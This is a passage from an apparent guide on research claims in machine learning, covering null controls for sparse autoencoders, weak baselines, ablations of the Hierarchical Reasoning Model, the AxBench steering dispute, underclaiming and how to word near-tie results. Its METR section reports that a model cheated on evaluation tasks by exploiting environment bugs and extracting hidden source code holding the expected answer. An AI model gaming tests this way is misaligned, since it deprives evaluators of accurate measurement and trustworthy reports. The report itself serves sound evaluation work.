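The tests that hold up best are those in which the score drops sharply when the component credited with the result is removed. Shuffling the explanations reduces Jev's correlation almost to zero. Shuffling an SAE's directions reduces its causal editing score from 0.697 to 0.290, although on other layers a trained SAE may do hardly better than an edit that changes nothing. Gupta and Gupta's random-direction control is another test of this kind.

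Reconstruction is not a valid test of whether an SAE has found the right features. Probing and automated interpretability can test whether an encoder has learned something, provided that researchers also report a random SAE's score. Neither tests the SAE's directions, and an interpretability score needs an untrained language model as a second control before it can support a claim about what the model learned. Faithfulness scores can rule out circuits that fail badly, but one circuit's small lead over another may disappear when researchers use a different kind of replacement signal.

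Passing a null control is only a minimum requirement for a test. Spurious correlation removal scores random SAEs at about zero and trained ones at 0.208, but it ranks a perfect SAE below many imperfect ones. So it can help show that an SAE has learned something, but not that one trained SAE is better than another.

Pushing a language model's activations in random directions is the right control for the claim that the model uses a complaint direction. A probe trained on random labels is the right control for the weaker claim that the activations contain information about complaints. The claim that the model learned the direction in training also requires a comparison with an untrained copy of the model.

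## How claims come to say more than the experiment showed

Even when a test is sound and its null control works, the claim about its result can be too strong. The new message sorter got 198 of 200 messages right, and the word counter got 196. In a summary, the sorter's developers might write that it outperforms word counting, without mentioning that this was one test of 200 messages. In the discussion, they might add that it wins because it draws on the language model's internal representation, although they never tested another explanation. The title might then call it a method that understands complaints. Each change is small, but the title needs far more evidence than four messages that only one of the sorters got right.

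### A warning from 2018

In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) criticised four habits they saw in the field: presenting speculation as explanation, failing to identify which change produced an improvement, using mathematics to impress readers, and choosing words that suggested more than the work showed.

In language modelling, for example, researchers had credited a series of published improvements to new network designs. Melis and colleagues compared the designs on an equal footing and found that the gains had come from better hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before training. The LSTM, a design that had hardly changed since 1997, then topped the leaderboard.

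Papers can also present an earlier guess as fact. The paper that introduced batch normalisation, a technique for training neural networks, attributed its success to a reduction in "internal covariate shift" but never said how to measure that shift. Some research suggests that the explanation is wrong, but other papers describe it as well known.

Lipton and Steinhardt included examples from their own papers and said they could only speculate about whether the habits were spreading. Their essay shows that these habits exist but not how common they are. Other researchers have since measured some of them.

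### Baselines that score below their known value

An improvement can look larger than it is because the baseline did badly. Results tables in graph learning, which deals with networks such as papers linked by citations, usually compare a new method with several older ones. The older methods' scores depend partly on how carefully someone tuned them.

*A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026) used a language model to extract 27,723 results on 111 datasets from 885 peer-reviewed papers. In 67.1% of the papers, at least one result was significantly worse than a score another paper had already reported for the same method on the same dataset.

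That figure is less alarming than it sounds. The papers have 31 results each on average, so two-thirds of them would contain a low result even if only 3.5% of results were too low, independently of each other. Chance also raises the figure, because each result is compared with the best earlier score. If ten equally good runs differ only by luck, the best will average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. Ritzert did not correct for the number of comparisons, and counted any difference as significant when neither paper reported a standard deviation. Some pairs of results may also come from different test set-ups that the software did not distinguish.

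The size of the shortfalls is better evidence of a problem. Ritzert compared each one with the distance to the record, the best score that any method has reached on the dataset:

share of the gap closed = |score in the paper − best known score| / |score in the paper − record|

In 38.5% of cases, the baseline's best known score closed at least half of the gap between the score the paper reported for it and the record. Suppose a paper reports 80% for a baseline that has reached 86% elsewhere, and the record is 90%. The better score closes six of the ten points. If the paper's new method scores 88%, it appears to beat the baseline by eight points, but it beats the baseline's best known score by only two. Near a ceiling, the share of the gap closed can be large even when the baseline's shortfall hardly matters. If the reported score is 98.0%, the best known score is 98.2% and the record is 98.3%,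 the better score closes two-thirds of the gap by adding 0.2 points.

Low baselines were less common on datasets from the Open Graph Benchmark, which has its own leaderboard. This fits Ritzert's argument that authors need a place to look up a baseline's best score, although these datasets may differ from the rest in other ways.

One of the simplest baselines in this field is a plain neural network that ignores the connections between items. In 57.3% of the papers that used the Cornell dataset, every graph method scores below the best known result for such a network. Ritzert included scores published later, so the researchers couldn't always have known this. Still, if a network that ignores the graph does so well on Cornell, a high score there is poor evidence that a method makes good use of the graph.

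The problem isn't limited to comparisons between papers. In AutoTuneBench, a 10.6-fold speed-up shrank to 2.03-fold against a fair baseline.

### Credit for the wrong component

Even if the baseline is fair and the improvement is real, developers may credit the wrong part of their system. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported that a network with only 27 million parameters scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, while OpenAI's much larger o3-mini-high scored 34.5%. Each ARC-AGI-1 task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid.

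The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) has a fast module for detailed computation and a slow module for planning. The slow module updates once for every few steps of the fast one. Wang and colleagues based this design on the way brain regions work at different speeds. They wrote that the results showed HRM's potential as an advance towards "general-purpose reasoning systems".

ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, then tested which parts of HRM produced the score. In *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025), it changed parts of the model and its training separately. It used ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation tasks, and reports HRM's original score on them as 41%.

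| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer of the same size in place of the two modules | Within about 5 points of HRM |
| Up to two passes through the network in training instead of one | 13 points higher |
| Up to eight passes instead of one | Score doubles |
| Training only on the examples from the 400 evaluation tasks | 31% instead of 41% |
| 300 altered copies of each task instead of 1,000 | Almost no change |

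HRM makes a prediction on each pass of an outer loop, then decides whether to stop or run again from its last internal state. The loop helps mainly during training. Models trained with more passes scored over 15 points higher, even with only one pass at test time.

Wang and colleagues described this loop, but they gave the hierarchy much more prominence. The ordinary transformer came within about five points of the hierarchical model, without being tuned for the task and with less computation. With a single pass, the two were level. The hierarchy may help a little, but it can't explain most of the score.

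ARC Prize's own conclusion that learning from other tasks brings "limited benefits" is harder to accept. HRM had trained on examples from 960 tasks, including the 400 evaluation tasks but not their test answers. ARC Prize based its conclusion on the fact that training on those 400 alone still gave 31%. But training on one of the 400 tasks can also help with another, and ARC Prize guesses that training on each one separately would give about 21%. If that guess is right, about half of HRM's original score came from learning across tasks.

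The figure of 27 million parameters also excludes a large table of learned values. HRM answers using the new grid and an identification code for the puzzle, without the task's example pairs. It uses the code to look up values in the table that determine which rule to apply. *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) reports that the table has 448.7 million parameters and the rest of the model has 27.3 million. The total of 476 million overstates how many parameters HRM uses for any one answer, because it needs only one table entry per puzzle. But the table matters when comparing models by size. The Tiny Recursive Model, a later design, has a network a quarter as large as HRM's, but it is only about 4% smaller when the tables are included.

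Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) write in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* that it remains unclear how much of this smaller model's performance comes from its architecture, from computation at test time or from assumptions specific to the task.

### Unequal preparation

Two models can be tested on the same benchmark after very different amounts of training on tasks like those in it. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) studied this in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They tested 56 base models, which are language models without the usual later training to follow instructions, on MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, and GSM8K, which has multi-step math problems.

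From late 2023, developers increasingly included material in their training data that resembled benchmark tasks, such as questions with answers. This doesn't mean they trained on the test questions, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't consider it misconduct. But it could make newer models look better than older ones for reasons unrelated to any general improvement. To compare the two groups at equal training cost, they fitted

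accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

where C is the computation used in training, c is the point at which models start to do better than guessing, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for earlier ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage.

They then trained all 56 models further on the same task data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K, and fitted the formula again. As a check, they also gave this extra training to one of two copies of each older model. The table shows the estimated advantages in percentage points.

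| Comparison | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models over older ones, as released | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| The same models after equal extra training | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Older models with extra training over older models without it | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| Those two groups after further equal training | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The half-point advantages are not statistically significant. That alone doesn't show that the groups are equal, but a fall from 19.1 points to 0.5 is hard to explain unless preparation accounted for most of the difference. A ceiling doesn't seem to be hiding a difference either, because scores still closely tracked training computation after the extra training.

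Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also tested the models on two other benchmarks, ARC Challenge (school-level questions, unrelated to ARC-AGI) and HellaSwag (common sense). The newer models had no clear lead when the test scored the probability each model assigned to each possible answer, but they had a large lead when it listed the same answers as options to choose from, as MMLU does. The newer models were apparently better at the multiple-choice format, and they probably hadn't just memorised MMLU's questions.

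Whether the original comparison was fair depends on the claim it is used to support. Newer models, used as released, answer multiple-choice questions better. But the results do not support the claim that newer models learn more from the same amount of computation, because testing that would require comparing models with equal preparation.

### AxBench and its rebuttal

A dispute about steering also concerns preparation. Steering means changing a model's activations so that its output includes a chosen concept. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with other steering methods on two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. It took 500 concepts for each of two layers in each model from published lists of SAE features and their automatically written descriptions.

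For each concept, Wu and colleagues used each method to try to add the concept to the model's answers to ten ordinary instructions. Another language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The final score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so an answer rated 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, while one rated 2, 2 and 0 gets 0. They also tested how well each method could detect a concept in a text. The table gives average scores for some of the methods.

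| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labelled data | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Word counts | – | 0.914 |

Prompting tells the model to include the concept. LoRA trains a small set of added weights. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced in the paper, learns one direction for both detection and steering. Difference in means uses the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it.

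The SAE's detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917 when Wu and colleagues chose its feature with the same labelled examples that the other methods used. Most of its disadvantage in detection therefore came from how its feature was chosen, not from the SAE itself. Even then, it did about as well as word counts, which benefit from regularities in the test's artificial texts. Choosing features this way did not improve steering. A linear probe was also excellent at detection and poor at steering, so a method's performance on one task can't be inferred from its performance on the other.

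In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that AxBench understated what SAEs can do, partly because the published feature descriptions are poor. They matched features to the topic tags, such as "baseball", that users add to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For each feature, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active, and looked for tags that this share predicted well. They dropped rare tags and features that seemed to have little influence on the output, then kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs.

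Steering Gemma-2-9B with these features worked much better than in AxBench. At several of the 11 sites tested, the scores were about the same as LoRA's in AxBench, but prompting still did better.

The title goes further than that result. It continues "Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines", while the abstract says that SAEs come "close to on par" with LoRA, and the list of contributions says that they are not fully competitive with prompting. Prompting is both the simplest and the strongest baseline in AxBench. The title is true if a linear probe counts as a simple baseline, but that was already true before the new experiment, because SAEs had beaten the linear probe in AxBench by 0.165 to 0.098.

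The comparison with LoRA also uses different concepts for each method. Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from AxBench, where the task was to add concepts from the published feature lists. They tested their SAE features on adding Stack Exchange topics, which may be easier. Prompting also scored higher on these topics than on the AxBench concepts, and they suggest that the model may understand the simpler labels better. LoRA might have scored higher on them for the same reason.

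The scores also depend on which features are selected. An SAE on this model can have 131,000 features, and someone who wants to steer towards a particular concept can't limit the choice to the 50 that work best. When Jørgensen and Hansen tried 100 random features with their published descriptions, the scores were about as low as in AxBench. Features selected by their own procedure scored higher even with the published descriptions, so the improvement doesn't come only from better labels.

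Wu and colleagues write that they chose the steering strength separately for every concept in AxBench. Jørgensen and Hansen also chose a separate strength for each feature, but they say that AxBench used one strength for all features. Separate tuning is therefore unlikely to explain Jørgensen and Hansen's higher scores, although they did have more instructions to tune on.

Their evidence supports a narrower claim, that some SAE features steer Gemma-2-9B far better than AxBench's averages suggest if researchers select and label them with tagged data. This is compatible with AxBench's results. That paper's title also leaves out a condition. It says that "even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders", but Wu and colleagues attribute part of the SAEs' poor performance to the feature descriptions. A fair test of the stronger claim would give LoRA, difference in means and prompting the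 same Stack Exchange topics, and train the methods that need training on the same tagged posts.

### Small experiments and large words

Researchers on small projects are particularly likely to overstate their results, because they often lack the resources for the runs that would show where a result stops holding.

The easiest way to save compute is to train each method once, but one method may then lead only because of its random seed. Suppose two methods are equally good and each one's score has a standard deviation of one point across seeds. If each is run once, one of them will lead by at least two points about 16% of the time. If a researcher instead compares the best of five runs of the new method with a single run of the baseline, the new method will lead by 1.2 points on average, even though it is no better.

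Testing only one or two models can be just as misleading. AxBench covers two models from the same family. Jørgensen and Hansen also tried a model from another family, Llama-3.1-8B, with a different set of SAEs, but report in an appendix that they did not manage to steer it well. Their title refers to LLMs in general, and readers who stop at the abstract won't learn about the poor result on Llama.

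The test set may also be small. ARC Prize ran HRM on 100 hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks, and it scored 32%, down from 41% on the public tasks. By itself, this drop is weak evidence that HRM overfit the public tasks, because the 95% Wilson interval for 32 out of 100 is 24% to 42%, which includes the public score. The hidden and public tasks may also differ in difficulty.

There is better evidence against calling HRM a step towards general-purpose reasoning. It was nearly perfect at difficult Sudoku puzzles and at finding optimal paths through mazes, but scored only 2% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the grid benchmark. Because HRM depends on its table of identification codes, it can't attempt a grid puzzle whose code it didn't see in training. The experiments show that a small network can learn some difficult puzzles from few examples, but "reasoning" suggests an ability that carries over to new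 puzzles.

Lipton and Steinhardt discuss the same problem with "reading comprehension", researchers' name for the task of answering questions about a passage. In one dataset of news stories, a single sentence was enough to answer 73% of the questions, and only 2% required several sentences. A system could therefore do well at "reading comprehension" without connecting one sentence to another. They also note that "generalisation" can mean doing well on new items from the same source or doing well in a new setting. An experiment often tests only new items from the same source, but readers may assume the result covers new settings too.

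Interpretability papers also use words that can imply more than the experiment showed. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi and colleagues recorded the strength of the evidence and of the wording for 186 claims from 50 papers. Evidence could show a correlation, the effect of an intervention, or what would have happened on a particular input if something inside the model had been different. About half of the claims could be read as stronger than their evidence. Typical examples were saying that a model "encodes" a concept based on a probing result, and calling a set of components "the circuit" for a behaviour based on a patching result, when other components might produce it too.

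This was a pilot study, and it assumed fixed meanings for common verbs. Some authors may use "encodes" to mean only that a probe can find the information. Their claim would then be correct but easy to misunderstand. Joshi and colleagues blame the field's unsettled vocabulary and don't say that the findings are unreliable.

Their distinction also applies to the steering dispute. Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that steering confirms what a feature represents. Successful steering does show that the feature can push the output towards a topic, but the same push might affect several concepts at once, or work in a way that the model doesn't use when it writes about the topic unprompted.

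### Claims that are too weak

Researchers who try to avoid exaggeration can also mislead their readers. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) describes how papers on language technology made current systems look worse than they were, often by citing old failures.

A well-known experiment from 2017 added distracting sentences to the passages in a reading test. The best system scored 81 on the original test and 39 on the altered one. By 2019, a newer model scored 69 on the same altered test, but later papers still cited the 2017 result as a weakness of current systems. On another test, which asks what a pronoun refers to, BERT did slightly worse than guessing, and the later model DeBERTa reached 96%.

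Bowman sampled ten language-model analysis papers from a 2021 conference. Five studied only BERT, which came out in 2018, and none studied a model released after the summer of 2019. Ten papers are too few for a precise estimate, and Bowman found a somewhat shorter delay between a model's release and its analysis at another conference later that year. The delay is often reasonable because careful analysis takes time, but it is a mistake to write about "language models" when the evidence comes from one old model.

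Bowman thinks such claims do practical harm. If researchers tell a company that its system doesn't understand language, and the company can see that the system does its job, the company has less reason to believe them when they warn that the system is biased. People also prepare badly for the effects of technology they believe doesn't work.

The negative results on SAEs are also easy to overstate. The claim "SAEs are bad at steering" leaves out that AxBench tested particular SAEs, with automatically generated descriptions, on two models. Similarly, if a small project trains an SAE once and sees no improvement, that is weak evidence about SAEs in general, especially if the baseline left almost no room to improve.

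Bowman suggests that anyone who reports a failure should say what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best current ones, and whether someone designed the test to trick it or a similar model. He doesn't ask for the same details about successes, because developers usually make sure that a new model can still do what the previous one could, while old failures often disappear.

Explaining how a test was designed matters most when researchers have built a harder test from a model's own errors. The word counter got four messages wrong, so it scores 0% on a test of only those four. Reporting that score without saying why the test contained only those messages would make a method with 98% accuracy look useless.

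## How to word the result

The developers of the new message sorter have a near-tie to report, 198 correct messages against 196. They can overstate it by claiming a win, or understate their work by leaving out something they did establish. The table gives wordings for six possible results near a ceiling. The first row covers this near-tie, and each of the others covers a different hypothetical result.

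| What the researchers observed | What they may say | What they may not say |
|---|---|---|
| A tie without enough headroom: 198 against 196, with four baseline errors | "The new method got 198 of 200 messages right and the word counter 196. With four errors to correct, even a perfect score would not have been a significant gain." | "The new method is more accurate." "The methods are equally accurate." |
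| Equivalence within a stated margin: on 2,000 messages, a difference of 0.2 points (90% interval −0.3 to 0.7), with a margin of one point set beforehand | "On mail like this, the two methods' accuracies are within one point of each other." | "The methods are identical." "They do equally well on difficult messages." |
| A new method below a baseline at the ceiling: 190 against 196, with six new errors and no corrections | "The new method is less accurate than the word counter on messages like these. The test left it little room to do better." | "Language-model activations are no use for sorting mail." |
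| A mechanism shown by intervention while scores tie: removing one direction lowers the new method's score from 198 to 124, and random changes of the same size do not | "The new method depends on this direction when it sorts these messages." | "This direction makes the new method better than word counting." "This is how language models recognise complaints." |
| A mechanism score that a null control also reaches: a probe finds complaints with 97% accuracy in the language model and 96% in an untrained copy | "The activations contain information about complaints. The probe's score is not evidence that the model learned it in training." | "The model learned to represent complaints." "The model learned nothing about complaints." |
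| A difference only in cost or reliability: two language-model methods both get 198 right, but A costs 60% less than B and changes fewer answers when run again | "A is cheaper and more consistent than B, at the same score on this test. The word counter is cheaper than either and never changes its answer." | "A is the better classifier." |

A tie without headroom is the hardest of these results to word, because the evidence supports neither "better" nor "equal". Reporting the two counts is clearer than any adjective. Some readers will take "comparable", for example, to mean that the difference wasn't significant, and others that it is too small to matter, which only an equivalence test can show.

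*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* gives a real example of a mechanism score that a null control nearly reaches. Its abstract reports the scores of trained SAEs and controls side by side and concludes that current metrics are "insufficient to certify" that SAEs have learned meaningful features. This wording leaves open what the SAEs did learn. The later discussion of the artificial data is less careful. It says that SAEs "fail at their core objective", even though TopK found nearly all the features in one version of the test.

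### An abstract before and after

Suppose the developers also ran an intervention in which they removed the complaint direction from a middle layer of the language model. Their classifier reads a late layer. Its score fell from 198 to 124, while changes of the same size in 20 random directions left it between 196 and 198. They chose this test before seeing any scores. When they trained the classifier with five different seeds, it scored between 196 and 199.

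The left column of the table is the abstract they might be tempted to write. The middle column is one that their evidence supports.

| Overstated | Revised | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| "Sorting customer complaints remains an unsolved challenge." | "A classifier that counts words sorts 196 of our 200 test messages correctly." | The baseline nearly solves this test, and readers should know that before they see the new score. |
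| "We present a method built on a language model's deep understanding of what customers mean." | "We compare it with a classifier that reads a language model's activations." | No experiment tested understanding. |
| "It outperforms the baseline and halves the error rate." | "The new classifier sorts 198 correctly (196 to 199 over five seeds), but the baseline left too few errors for this test to show an improvement." | The developers can't claim a win on four discordant messages. |
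| "Removing the complaint direction makes accuracy collapse, which proves that this direction explains the method's success." | "Removing one direction from a middle layer of the model lowers the score to 124, while changes of the same size in 20 random directions leave it at 196 or more. The classifier therefore depends on that direction for these messages." | The intervention shows that the classifier uses the direction. It can't explain an advantage that nobody has established. |
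| "Our results show that language models grasp human frustration, paving the way for more responsive customer service." | "We tested one language model on one team's mail and did not measure whether the team answers complaints sooner." | The first half of the original goes beyond the model and messages tested, and the second half is a usefulness claim without a test. |

The claim about halving the error rate is arithmetically correct, so it could mislead even a careful reader. The errors fall from four to two. If the word counter had made 60 errors, getting two more messages right would have reduced the total by only 3%. Relative reductions in errors look most impressive near the ceiling, where they depend on the fewest items, so researchers should give the counts there.

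The revision states the result of the intervention without hedging. Writing that the direction "may play a role" would understate the result, since the classifier got 74 fewer messages right when the direction was removed and at most two fewer after the random changes. The drop tells us about the language model because the developers removed the direction from a middle layer and read the result from a late one. If the classifier had read only the complaint direction, removing it would have left the classifier with no input, and the drop would have shown nothing about the language model.

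The developers planned the intervention in advance, so they could also begin the abstract with its result, which has the best evidence. The comparison with the word counter would then be background.

### Where to put the limit

Many readers see only the title, the abstract or one figure, so they will miss a limitation stated only at the end of the paper.

A title doesn't have to mention the tie if it makes no comparison with other methods, as in "One Direction in a Language Model Affects How It Sorts Complaints." The title "Language Models Understand Complaints" would claim far too much. A title that does compare methods should include the comparison's main condition, which both titles in the AxBench dispute left out.

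The abstract should state the limit in the same sentence as the score or in the next one. Otherwise, someone who quotes the sentence about 198 correct messages will leave out the four errors.

Figures need a warning in the caption because people copy them into slides and posts without the surrounding text. If a bar chart shows 98% and 99% on an axis that starts at 97.5%, the new method's bar is three times as tall as the baseline's. The caption could read: "Messages sorted correctly, out of 200. The axis starts at 97.5%. The word counter left four errors to correct." *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* states in the caption of its main results figure that the error bars cover three seeds and the interpretability scores come from a single run, so readers can learn this without the paper's main text.

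Five facts should accompany the result, in the abstract if there is room and otherwise where the paper first gives the scores:

- The baseline's score on the same items.
- The number of errors the baseline made. A score of 98% leaves four errors on 200 messages and 200 errors on 10,000, and only the second leaves enough room for a useful comparison. If the researchers checked the labels, they should also say how many of the errors were real.
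- The tuning effort for each method, including how many settings the researchers tried and which data they used to choose among them.
- The number of seeds and the range of scores, and whether the headline figure is an average or a single run.
- Whether the researchers set the mechanism question before they saw the scores. If they tested 50 directions and report the one with the largest effect, readers need to know about the other 49.

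Tuning can easily produce a difference as large as the one in the example. Suppose a method's true accuracy is 98% with every setting, and the developers try ten settings and report the best score on the 200 test messages. If the settings make errors independently, the best one gets 198 or more right about 93% of the time. Real settings tend to fail on the same messages, which lowers that figure. But if the developers used the test messages to choose the setting, a score of 198 would not be evidence that the new method is better than the word counter.

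A question that came up only after the tie can still lead to a sound finding. The researchers should call the result exploratory and repeat the intervention on new messages.

### METR at the limit of its tests

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, twice had to report results in 2026 that its tests could not measure well. Its main measure is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which a model's predicted chance of success is 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR times skilled people on most of the tasks and fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the human time. If a model succeeds at most of the long tasks, its horizon lies near or beyond the length of the longest tasks in the suite, and the estimate depends on very few results.

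METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives the estimate as at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. When METR added the model to its public chart in May, it warned beside the chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so readers will see the warning along with the result.

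The phrase "at least" could still mislead people. It sounds as if the data rule out a horizon below 16 hours, but the 95% interval starts at 8.5 hours. Sixteen hours is the longest horizon METR trusts its tasks to measure, not a statistical lower bound. A fuller wording would be: "Our estimate is at or above 16 hours, the longest horizon our tasks can measure reliably. The 95% interval is 8.5 to 55 hours."

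The difficulty with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was cheating, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested on the same agent software. METR (2026) gives three estimates, which depend on how it counts these attempts.

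| How METR counts the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work, because excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. METR wrote that it does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It could have defended reporting only the 11.3 hours from its standard method, but readers would not have learned that one scoring decision changes the result more than twentyfold.

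METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks, and so could not fully automate AI research. It explained that it based this conclusion on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend. These are weaker support than a direct measurement, partly because OpenAI supplied the scores. METR also disclosed, above the summary, that OpenAI had to review and approve the post, and said that the review did not change its conclusions.

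By November, METR had acknowledged the limit in the title of an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The new tasks give models room to improve, but a task that every model fails can't rank them either.

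### What journals and conferences require

Some researchers overstate a tie because they believe a paper must beat its baselines to be published. Neither NeurIPS nor *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) requires this.

Every NeurIPS paper must include a completed checklist, in which NeurIPS asks whether the main claims in the abstract and introduction match the results, including how far the results can be expected to generalise. Those sections should also state important assumptions and limitations. Authors must say how they chose their settings and what kind of variation their error bars cover. NeurIPS warns them against symmetric error bars that include impossible values, such as negative error rates. The common formula for a confidence interval produces such an error bar when it gives the new method's accuracy an upper limit of 100.4%.

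None of the 16 items on the NeurIPS paper checklist is about whether a method beats a baseline. Answering "no" to an item is generally not grounds for rejection, and NeurIPS instructs reviewers not to penalise honesty about limitations.

However, reviewers also judge a paper's significance and originality. In its reviewing guidelines, NeurIPS (2026) lists several questions about significance, including whether a paper handles a difficult task better than earlier work and whether it advances understanding. A new insight into existing methods counts as original. For papers that design or analyse benchmarks, in a separate track on evaluations and datasets, NeurIPS (2026) says, "Beating a baseline is not required."

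NeurIPS also has a category for negative results, but the result must contradict a popular belief, and authors have to do a deeper analysis than just reporting that an experiment was disappointing. A tie with a word counter on 200 messages would not meet these requirements.

TMLR's *Acceptance Criteria* are closer to the practice this section recommends. Reviewers judge whether accurate and convincing evidence supports the claims, and whether the paper clearly communicates findings that would interest some of the journal's readers. If the evidence doesn't fully support the claims, the authors can run more experiments or reduce the claims. Failing to set a new benchmark record isn't grounds for rejecting a paper as uninteresting.

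TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies* allow work of modest significance if it meets the criteria, but not bold statements without evidence. The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR) also requires experiments or theory to support every claim.

By these standards, TMLR could reject the overstated abstract for its claims. The revised one would pass the first question, but the second is less certain. TMLR says, for example, that reviewers could reject a class project for lack of interest if it repeats a published experiment without any wider lesson. Reviewers might reject a bare tie on 200 messages for the same reason. The intervention gives the paper a better chance, particularly if readers can learn something from it about other models.

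### Whether modest wording costs publication or readers

Written rules don't show how reviewers behave. A NeurIPS reviewer with many papers to review may well prefer one that claims a win, and the question about improving on previous work gives that reviewer a reason to mark down a paper that doesn't. This is a fair objection, and the guidelines contain no evidence against it.

But researchers with a modest result can still publish it, for example in the journal TMLR. *2024 TMLR Annual Report* (Cho, Kamath and colleagues, 2024) counts more than 908 papers published in 2024, up from 550 the year before. It doesn't give the number that reported a tie, so the figures show only that the journal is active. TMLR also gives some papers a certification that lets their authors apply to present them at NeurIPS or two other large conferences. The certification is selective, so a modest paper may get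 into the journal without reaching a conference audience.

If a paper overstates its result, reviewers who count the four discordant messages will trust the rest of it less, and the authors may have to cut the claims anyway. If the reviewers miss the problem, it becomes harder to fix, because NeurIPS (2026) doesn't allow substantial changes to the title or abstract after acceptance. NeurIPS also publishes the reviews of accepted papers.

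The best response is usually to change the paper's main claim. The developers can present the intervention as their contribution and the near-tie as the setting in which they ran it. If the near-tie is their only result, they would do better to test both methods on harder messages than to look for more exciting wording.

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* and The Decoder's article on Claude Mythos both put METR's failed measurements in the headline. The reports attracted readers' attention because METR could explain why the measurement failed, and the explanation was interesting. But a tie between two message sorters won't make the news however its developers word it, and two headlines about famous AI models are weak evidence for how readers will respond to ordinary papers.

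Readers can misunderstand even careful wording. METR explains on its page that an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can automate every job, or that a model can work alone for eight hours. Yet MIT Technology Review found that people often misinterpreted the original chart because its measures are complex, according to Newsroom America. A count such as "198 of 200, against 196" is much harder to misread.
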